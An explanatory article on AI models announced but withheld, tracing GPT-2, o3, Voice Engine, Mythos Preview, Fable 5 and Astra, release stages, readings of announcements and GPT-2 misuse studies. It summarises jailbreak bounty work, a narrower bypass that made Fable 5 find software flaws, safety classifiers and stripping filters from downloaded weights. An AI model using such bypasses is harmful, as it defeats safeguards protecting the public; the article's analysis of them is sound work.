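# AI models announced but not released: what happened next, and how to read such announcements

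## What it means to announce an AI model without releasing it

AI developers often show the public a new model before the public can use it. They may publish test scores, sample outputs or a filmed demonstration, and the wait for the model itself can last weeks or years. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in a broadcast on December 20, 2024 (Simon Willison, *Live blog*, 2024). It released o3 on April 16, 2025 (Jeremy Kahn, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, 2025). OpenAI also showed Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, on March 29, 2024, but told Fortune (2024) that it would "not widely release this technology at this time". In March 2025, TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) reported that Voice Engine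 was still in limited preview.

During those waits, both were announced-but-withheld models, meaning models whose abilities the developer has publicly shown or described but which the public cannot use. The wait ends at general availability, when any ordinary customer or member of the public can use the model, even if they have to pay. Access for a few chosen testers does not count as release. A written description is enough to count as an announcement. On August 7, 2026, for example, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a short account of a jump in coding and hacking ability in a coming model called Astra. Rumours do not count, so o3 was still unannounced minutes before its broadcast, when Willison was weighing gossip about it against gossip about something called GPT-4.5.

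The definition excludes secret internal models. Developers use new models in-house to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and they may say nothing about it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, classes any system that outsiders cannot access as "fully closed", whether or not it has been publicly announced. In the extreme case, only a select group inside the company knows that the system exists. Solaiman's examples of publicly known closed systems are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, points out that the public learns what a released system can do at launch or shortly after, and that nobody can be sure developers assess their internal systems in the same way. An announcement at least gives outsiders a claim to check and a starting date for tracking what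 happens to the model.

One model can pass through several of these conditions. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Employees used the model without a formal launch for six weeks before Anthropic published the card on April 7, along with its decision not to make the model generally available. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some internal models later reach the public and others never do. Internal use can also continue after release, so Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internally deployed models by the sensitive work they do inside a laboratory, whether or not customers also have them. The narrower term "internal-only model"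 means a model that nobody outside the developer uses.

A product withdrawn after launch differs from one that was withheld, because the public has already had access to it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended it for all users on June 12. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the suspension ended on July 1. Microsoft had earlier taken down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after users got it to post offensive messages. Companies also retire models routinely, and OpenAI (2025) has since removed o3 from ChatGPT.

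### From a trained model to a released one

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant with particular behaviors and limits. The developer saves snapshots of the model along the way, and these can behave differently. Anthropic distinguishes the final snapshot of Mythos Preview from earlier ones and from a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A test result from an early snapshot may not hold for the final one, so some of the testing has to wait until training is over.

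Safety testing is slow partly because old tests can stop giving reliable results. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score could have reflected great skill or answers leaked into the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, and had experts direct the model against a hardened web browser and operating system, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Government bodies and other outside testers also need time with a model. Some reviews take place before employees can use a model widely, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, the first it had held at that stage. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that it spent six months on safety research, risk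 assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4.

Once testing shows what the safeguards have to stop, developers have to build them. The main ones on Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model, and pass them to a weaker model to answer. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. In its bounty programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would defeat the filters across a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. Some narrower tricks did work, and researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Their report led to the export controls. In under three weeks Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique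 in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more innocent programming requests.

Running cost has nothing to do with danger, but it can hold up a release just as well. Every answer uses computing power, and a company may be able to afford a demonstration of a model that it could not afford to serve to millions of people. One remedy is distillation, which means training a smaller and cheaper model to imitate a larger one. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views* expected laboratories to keep their biggest models back, "not only because it's not economical but also because it risks distillation" by others, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them. Capacity can run short even for a model that is ready. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, yet planned to take it out of the standard subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough computing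 power to put it back. (The lower price is suggestive at best, since a company can cut a price without cutting a cost.)

Developers also adjust the model's behaviour, and much of that work is deciding what it should refuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Each adjustment can reopen a vulnerability that an earlier one closed, so the company reruns old jailbreaks against the new model, and testing and adjustment repeat.

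Outsiders can rarely tell which of these jobs is causing a delay. A company short of chips and a company waiting for test results both have a model that works in a demonstration but nobody can buy.

### Forms of access

Solaiman describes release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. At more open levels, outsiders can study the model more and the developer has less control over what they do with it.

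Most people use AI models through a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the model runs on the developer's servers. An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model on those servers. Outsiders can then test the model systematically and build products on it, while the developer can still track use, limit the rate of requests and cut customers off. The developer loses that control if it lets people download the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, because anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model privately and remove its filters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited this loss of control when he postponed a downloadable model in July 2025 for more safety tests. Samaa TV quoted him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every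 customer in June 2026 only because it had never released the weights.

Restricted access limits who may use a model, whatever its technical form. The developer vets organisations or people and sets terms of use. For example, Voice Engine's testers promised not to impersonate anyone without consent, and the partners who received Mythos Preview could use it only for cybersecurity. A related idea is "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. Restrictions are hard to enforce on anything that people can copy. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

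A staged release widens access in steps, with pauses to watch for harm. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in order of size: 124 million parameters (learned numbers) in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). OpenAI staged access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities by user group, starting with a small set of testers and later adding defenders. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then an API, then weights. OpenAI staged Voice Engine by feature. The model was already producing ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023 and six preset voices for developers that November, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).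 In March 2024, OpenAI showed that the model could copy any voice from a recording, but held that feature back.

Releasing a model in stages makes it harder to say when it came out. Anyone could download the smallest version of GPT-2 on the day it was announced, so it makes more sense to measure the wait for the largest version.

### Six endings

An episode that begins with such an announcement can end, or fail to end, in six ways.

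1. The developer releases the same model. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 nine months after announcing it.
2. The developer releases a changed model under the same name. OpenAI went on improving o3 during the four months between showing and release, as Beebom reported.
3. A successor release, often under another name, brings the ability to the public. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general use in April 2026 and launched Fable 5 in June.
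4. Access stays restricted. As of September 2026, OpenAI offered voices made from recordings only to "eligible customers", who had to contact its sales team.
5. The model never comes out. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich announced a replica of GPT-2 in 2019, meaning to publish it, and decided against it after talking to other researchers.
6. The case is still open. Astra was in this position from August 7, 2026 until OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) marked its release on September 3.

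The last three endings are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Developers do not have to say when they have abandoned a model, and a limited preview may lead to a wider release or stay limited permanently. In March 2025, an observer could reasonably have classified Voice Engine under either the fourth ending or the sixth.

### Releasing a model and releasing an ability

Mythos Preview fits more than one of these endings, depending on whether one tracks the model or its level of ability. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", and went on to name the safe use of "Mythos-class models at scale" as its eventual goal. Nine weeks later the company launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this as a move from a model for which no existing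 safeguards were sufficient to a public version in less than three months. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself, but measured by ability, the release lag (the time from first public showing to general availability of the model or of equal ability) was 63 days.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, in the more than 95 per cent of sessions that trigger no classifier. The remaining sessions include hacking, the main reason Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. So the public got the general programming and research skill within nine weeks, but not the hacking skill. Voice Engine, by contrast, was already in use in public products while its most sensitive ability remained restricted. In both cases, whether the model has been released depends on which ability is meant.

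A developer decides what happens to its own model, but it has much less say over how long the ability stays scarce, because others may release something similar. Start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI decided to withhold its own, as Fortune noted at the time. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to prove that it could be done, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that holding back the last version of GPT-2 would not stop a motivated imitator.

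Whether to follow the model or the ability depends on the question. A bank that wants to know when criminals will be able to fake its customers' voices should follow the ability, from any supplier. A customer who wants to know whether published test scores describe the product on sale should follow the model, as should anyone checking whether a company kept its word. It is harder to establish that the ability has become available, because few outsiders can check whether another model equals the withheld one. People who never had access to the withheld model cannot run it beside its successor, and the samples that developers publish from closed systems can be cherry-picked, as Solaiman warns.

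## Four ways to read an announcement of an unreleased model

People who cannot run an unreleased model have to guess why its developer announced it. Four explanations have recurred since 2019. The developer may be holding back a dangerous model until defences are ready (the precaution reading). It may be seeking publicity. It may have a research result but no finished product yet, in which case the delay is ordinary lag. Or the announcement may reflect a growing private lead, in which the models developers use themselves are moving further ahead of the ones they let the public use.

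### Precaution

OpenAI made this argument when it withheld GPT-2. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give "the AI community more time to have a discussion". It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. The argument assumes only that a head start of some months is worth having, even if others are sure to reproduce the model. An outside defence, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued more from principle that AI research could not go on sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

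In 2026, Anthropic wanted the time for a more specific purpose, which was to let defenders repair software flaws before attackers could use such a model to break in through them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Like OpenAI, it expected the ability to spread, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

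Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the company was working towards general access as quickly as it could, and that it knew of no developer, itself included, that yet had strong enough safeguards. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

### Publicity

Within days, critics called the GPT-2 announcement a stunt. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* collected their complaints. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, objected that journalists had seen the large model before publication but no researcher he knew of had. Anima Anandkumar, another AI researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, according to Zachary Lipton's post on the blog *Approximately Correct* (2019). Lipton thought the work was good but ordinary, an advance that any of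 tens of laboratories might have made within a month or two, so he asked what OpenAI had achieved by withholding the model. OpenAI's post followed its explanation of the release strategy with a hiring notice.

The fullest version of the case comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. His post *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, written the day after the o3 broadcast, called the event "a carefully curated demo". OpenAI had chosen what to show, the public could not try the model, and nobody outside the company had tested it across different types of problem. Marcus also recalled demonstrations that had led to nothing the public could use, such as a Rubik's Cube display in 2019 and a tutor that OpenAI showed in May 2024. After an argument broke out over the scores, he objected in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that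 OpenAI's chart left out rival results about halfway between o3 and its predecessor, which made the leap look larger than it was.

A demonstration can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the developer picked the task, the budget and the comparison. The developer can also benefit without releasing the model, because investors and recruits respond to the announcement itself, and the first company to announce a result usually gets the credit, even if a competitor sells the product first.

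Marcus was sceptical again when OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. He asked whether the model would replace the company's general models or was a specialist for one kind of task.

### Ordinary lag

Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company had never released a narrowly focused model. He explained the wait in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* by saying that "public releases nowadays have high requirements for level of polish". He said a better version would follow in the coming months and fix some, but not all, of existing models' limitations. Altman had already told customers not to expect that level of mathematical ability "for many months", in a statement that a reader posted on the blog of Redwood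 Research, an AI safety organisation.

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists some of the dull work that polish involves: screens and menus, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and extra training in skills that customers want and AI researchers do not need, such as designing slides. A model that can prove theorems may be poor at all of these skills. Polish also includes dealing with running costs. Marcus had seen an estimate that each request to o3 might cost $1,000 and took it as a reason to doubt the achievement, but it is at least as good a reason to delay release.

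Unlike the other three, this explanation doesn't depend on the developer's motives. It would apply even if the model were harmless and the company were honest and not seeking attention.

### A growing private lead

In April 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers would have more and more reason to keep their best models to themselves. Once a model can do AI research, it may be worth more to its developer when used for that research than when sold as a product. A company with hundreds of human researchers could add the equivalent of tens of millions more. And if the first company to build human-level AI is likely to take most of the market, selling access to a very good model helps competitors. Apollo admitted that public evidence for the trend was limited. Its examples included an Anthropic employee's remark that the company had a model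 as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, argued in December 2026 that the gap will widen by default. As progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability. The delay may itself grow, because engineers preparing a release are not building the next model. Patel also expects developers to fear a public or government backlash once each new model threatens another group of jobs. The income from today's models also matters less and less to a company that believes it is close to superintelligence.

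The claim that such a gap exists has gained support since Apollo wrote. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Their accounts establish a gap in November 2026, but not how large it was a year or two earlier. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, pointed out that even one withheld model, Mythos Preview, gave a private company powerful means of attacking almost every well-known piece of software.

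Outsiders have trouble measuring the gap because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, internal use produces none of the signals that a public launch does. If an announcement is taken as evidence that a developer is hiding something, and silence as evidence that it is hiding something better, nothing could count against the theory. The theory can be tested if it predicts that the public will wait longer for each announced model or get less of it.

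### Where the readings disagree

The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect.

| Reading | Release lag | Model shown and model released | Rivals | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Depends on the danger and on how long defences take | Similar in general, with filters or vetting around the dangerous ability | Catch up in time, though some also hold back | Release without new safeguards or repairs; equally long waits for harmless models |
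| Publicity | Unpredictable, sometimes endless | The released model does worse, or needs far more computing power to do as well | Catch up quickly, because the result was less special than it looked | Prompt release of a model that does what the developer showed |
| Ordinary lag | Months, whatever the danger | The released model is cheaper and broader, perhaps weaker at the showpiece task | Release similar models at about the same time | A wait of years, or a finished and affordable model that stays unreleased |
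| Growing private lead | Lengthens from one episode to the next, in months or in ability | The released model is weaker than what staff are using by then | Fall behind, unless they have private models too | Steady or shrinking lags; public models as good as internal ones |

We can learn little from the length of a single wait, since nine months is compatible with every row. It is more useful to compare waits. If models with no stated danger take as long to arrive as those said to threaten the world's software, then danger does not determine the timing. The state of the released model also helps, since a model held back as a precaution should fall short of the announcement in one sensitive area, while one announced for publicity should disappoint more generally.

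Quick imitation by rivals is weaker evidence than it seems. It supports the critics' claim that the original result was nothing special, but OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 both predicted imitation and argued for delay anyway. Some imitators adopted the same policy. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a GPT-2-style model, and kept its large versions private.

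More than one reading can be true of the same announcement, because a company can mean its warning and also profit from it. In a 2019 post, Lipton allowed that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried and also noted the company's history of promoting immature work. Similarly, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned of severe harm to economies and national security, but it also listed famous partners, reported record coding scores and gave the price that participants will pay once their free use runs out.

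Some of the readings are also causally linked. The release chores Patel lists explain ordinary lag, and they are also the main reason Patel expects the private lead to grow. Precaution can increase that lead too. A developer that decides no safeguard is good enough for public release may keep using the model itself, so withholding it for safety also gives the developer a competitive advantage.

Patel thinks this is backwards, and that a developer should not use a model it doesn't trust with the public to help build that model's successor. He compares it to leaving a pit bull that is too dangerous for the park "home alone with your baby". An Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of the point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." What a developer lets its own staff do with a model in the meantime is therefore evidence of whether caution explains the delay. Tight internal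 limits support the precaution reading, while free use in building the next model suggests that caution is at most part of the reason.

### When to believe an announcement

Economists have studied a version of this problem in the computer industry, where "vaporware" means a product that a firm announces long before anyone can buy it and that arrives late or never. In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers so far ahead of delivery that the US Department of Justice accused it of trying to harm competitors. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) analyzes when buyers can learn anything from such an announcement.

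In their model, a firm is developing a product that will be either strong or weak. The firm already knows which, but buyers don't. Buyers can take an existing product from someone else now or go without one while they wait for the new one. The firm earns more if more buyers wait. Announcements cost the firm nothing, and buyers have no remedy if a promise turns out to be false.

If the firm will only ever launch one product, buyers learn nothing from its announcement. They know that a firm with a weak product would also call it strong, so they ignore the claim whether or not it is true.

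A second product changes the calculation, because by then buyers have seen the first one and can compare it with what the firm promised. Let θ be the chance that the firm's next product will be strong. It measures the firm's research ability, which the firm knows and buyers have to infer. A firm whose first product is weak does better to admit it if

δ × N × [θπ_H + (1 − θ)π_L] > M × π_L

The right side is the gain from lying, where M is the number of extra buyers who wait because of the lie and π_L is the profit from each of them on a weak product. The left side is the cost, where N is the number of buyers the firm loses next time because it lied, the bracket is the expected profit from each (π_H if the next product is strong, π_L if it is weak), and δ is the weight the firm puts on future profits. The cost rises with θ because a capable firm will probably have something good to sell next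 time and will need people to believe it.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that 20 buyers in 100 wait if the firm admits that its product is weak and 60 wait if it boasts. Each buyer who waits brings in $7 if the product is weak and $11 if it is strong. Lying about a weak product therefore earns an extra 40 × $7, or $280. In the next round, 67 buyers wait for a firm that was honest and 36 for one that lied, so the lie loses the firm 31 buyers. They are worth $217 if its next product is certain to be weak and $341 if it is certain to be strong. If the firm values future profits as much as present ones, the gain from lying equals the loss when θ, the chance that the next product is strong, is about one half. Firms lie when θ is lower than that and tell the truth when it is higher.

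Buyers in the model respond by discounting boasts without dismissing them. They fully believe admissions of weakness, because no firm gains by pretending that its product is weak. Admissions in AI announcements likewise deserve more trust than the claims around them. For example, Altman warned that the olympiad-level model was many months away, which gave customers a reason not to wait for it, and OpenAI acknowledged in its first post on GPT-2 that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

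But the model assumes that the product eventually ships and that everyone then sees how good it is. A withheld AI model may never ship. A false claim about it will be exposed only if outsiders get access, rivals reproduce the work, or the claim was precise enough to be proved wrong. A promise to release a model in January with a score of 88 per cent on a particular test can be checked, but the claim that a model is too dangerous to release can hardly be disproved while the developer withholds it.

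Being caught in a false announcement must also hurt the company. Mukherjee's *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* argues that watchful customers and media make a false preannouncement more damaging to the company that makes it. After o3's release, when a result from the broadcast did not readily replicate, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* that trust in OpenAI was now "extremely low" and advised people to ignore its video presentations until outsiders had checked them. This loss of trust matters to OpenAI only if customers and investors share it.

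Two features of the AI industry weaken this discipline further. The first is the belief that there will be a single decisive winner. In the vaporware model, a firm has no reason to be honest about its last product, because there is no later round in which it could be punished for lying. A developer convinced that its next system will win the whole market is in a similar position, and by this logic its announcements deserve less trust than those of a company that expects to sell upgrades for decades.

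The second way is to consider the audience. Choi and colleagues consider only buyers, who find out the truth by using the product. Investors, recruits and government officials may act on an announcement without using the model. Rivals may too. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines firms that make untruthful announcements to discourage competitors from developing the same product. An announcement can affect the market even if the product later fails. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that the announcement of DIVX, a home-video format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

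### Ranking the evidence

Some kinds of evidence leave outsiders almost wholly dependent on the developer's word, and others leave them hardly dependent on it at all.

A hand-picked demonstration is the weakest kind of evidence. It shows that the model succeeded at least once, but not how often it failed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked its GPT-2 samples by hand, and added that on familiar topics about half the model's attempts were reasonable. That success rate was more informative than the samples. Three months later the company published about 250,000 outputs for each model size and setting, which let researchers see ordinary failures as well as successes.

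A benchmark score that the developer reports itself comes next. A fixed set of questions lets readers compare models, but the developer still chooses which tests to report, how much computing power to use and whose results to put on the chart. It may also have trained the model on similar questions. Part of Marcus's complaint about o3 was that OpenAI had not made such training clear or reported a score without it. A reader of Marcus's first post, who had spent decades in database research, recalled that database vendors used to go further by building "benchmark specials", versions tuned to a particular test. These versions did achieve their scores, but sometimes with features, switched on by a secret setting, that customers could not safely use.

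Testing by outsiders is better, especially if they choose the tasks and publish the failures. The British government's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview while the public did not. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, of a kind that no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended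 target. Anthropic would have had little reason to volunteer most of those qualifications. Outside testers still depend on the developer for access and may see only an early version of the model.

A result that people can check without using the model is stronger evidence still. When Mythos Preview found the flaw in OpenBSD, the system's maintainers could examine their own code, and they repaired it. For flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but changing a single word would produce a different string. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written them down by April 2026. Nobody can test the claim today, but people can later discover whether it was false, which is the condition that the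 vaporware model requires. A developer could still quietly drop the cases that turned out badly, unless it has promised to reveal the document behind every hash.

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust. The author writes the argument in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement, but they don't need access to the model or trust in the company. The proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, what the successful one cost or how much a person contributed. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Checking such a proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but outsiders would need the full record of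 the attempt or the model itself to learn how much of the work Claude did, or whether the model could do as well on the next problem.

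## Was the stated danger real? The case of GPT-2

GPT-2 provides the longest record for testing a warning that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI eventually released the full model, and before it did, its staff and outside partners studied how people might abuse it.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening in a matching style, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam, abusive or faked social media posts, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a text generator would make it much cheaper.

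OpenAI therefore published a paper and the smallest of four versions, and withheld the other three, the training data and the training code. It set no timetable for releasing them and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI changed its position in May, when it adopted a "staged release" plan and released the second version.

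| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much smaller than the full model; gave researchers something to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Far less open to misuse than the full model; many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse; useful applications; early results from research partners |
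| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's; no strong evidence of misuse; a complete trial of staged release |

OpenAI never turned these reasons into conditions that an outsider could check. In May it listed factors it had weighed, including how easily each version produced coherent text, how soon others would copy it, the demand for good uses, and what experts inferred about misuse that nobody could observe, but said it was still unsure about some of them. In August it came closer to a condition, saying that it planned to release the full model within a few months but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change that plan. It did not say how bad the findings would have to be.

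### Testing the danger

OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The results from Cornell and Middlebury are the most relevant to the misuses OpenAI had named.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and the researcher Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early experiments, a person picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72 per cent of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*.

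In October they ran a test without the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each version, about 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The smallest of the three scored significantly lower than the others, but the difference between the top two could have been due to chance.

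Many readers said they couldn't follow the thread of the story. One noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. Solaiman and colleagues, whose report includes the study, add that readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

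The small gap between the 774-million version and the full model made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The gap was not statistically significant with 200 readers per version, but it may still have been real, and Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with a larger sample. The full model's best stories also did better, with 19 readers giving perfect marks against 14 for the 774-million version. The gap also looked small because OpenAI had already released the 774-million version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version. A developer can make every step look minor by releasing a model in enough steps. The last step was still the right one to measure in November, since nobody could take the 774-million version back. The harder decision had come in August, when OpenAI said that the research on credibility made it "generally more cautious"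 and released the 774-million version in the same post.

The October study also used only one news event and included no real article for comparison. A disinformation campaign needs readers to change their opinions or pass the story on, and readers who find a story credible don't necessarily do either.

At the Middlebury Institute, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie studied extremists, who would want a steady supply of text in their own style. They collected writings from four ideologies (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They then had every copy continue the same opening words about the greatest danger facing the world, listed the terms most distinctive of each copy, and checked whether software could sort the outputs by topic. Each copy had quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions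 of its sources, though with lapses. The white supremacist copy, for example, once attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual themes, apparently because the manifesto it was trained on quoted opposing arguments to rebut them.

The experiment showed that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way, but it couldn't show whether any of them wanted to, or whether machine-written propaganda would recruit anyone whom existing propaganda hadn't reached.

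### The detector

A good detector was the most useful defence the delay might have produced, because websites could use it to find and remove machine-written text. In May OpenAI published a simple one based on how often words and pairs of words occurred. Tested on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 passages, it was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74 per cent for the largest. By November OpenAI had a much better detector, which identified text from the largest version about 95 per cent of the time.

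That figure holds only under favourable conditions. Users can let GPT-2 choose among all possible next words or restrict it to, for example, the 40 most likely, and the two settings produce text with different statistical patterns. Some detectors trained on text from the restricted setting did no better than chance on text from the unrestricted one, although training on more varied samples largely fixed this. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only for passages of about 70 words or more, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Fine-tuning also made GPT-2's text harder to detect. In a small test by the Middlebury researchers, a detector built by another group missed most of the extremist output.

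Even a detector with 95 per cent accuracy would make mostly false accusations if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose one post in 100 on a website comes from a machine, and the detector is right about 95 per cent of posts of either kind. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five out of six accusations would be false. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accuracy. In November it released the full model without a detector that accurate, and advised combining detection with human judgement and with metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

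The Middlebury team found that a weak detector was better used to investigate whole accounts or networks. The detector they tested almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a single account or network, investigators would have good reason to suspect that a language model was being used there.

Nearly all of this evidence reached the public through OpenAI, which chose the partners and published their findings in its own report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey, recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

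### Copies

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but no one had yet published a copy of the full-sized model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published one later that month.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling did the work. They altered the published code of Grover, another GPT-2-style model, to match GPT-2's training task. As in OpenAI's paper, they collected the web pages behind links that Reddit users had voted up and used them as training data. The computing, which Google donated, would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the standard texts they tried.

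The students didn't have to invent much, because OpenAI had published the method and Grover's developers had published working code. The remaining work was mostly engineering. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, the Munich student who decided against publishing a replica, complains that the documentation for Google's AI chips was contradictory and that he could resolve some faults only by trial and error. Such problems delay a replication by weeks or months.

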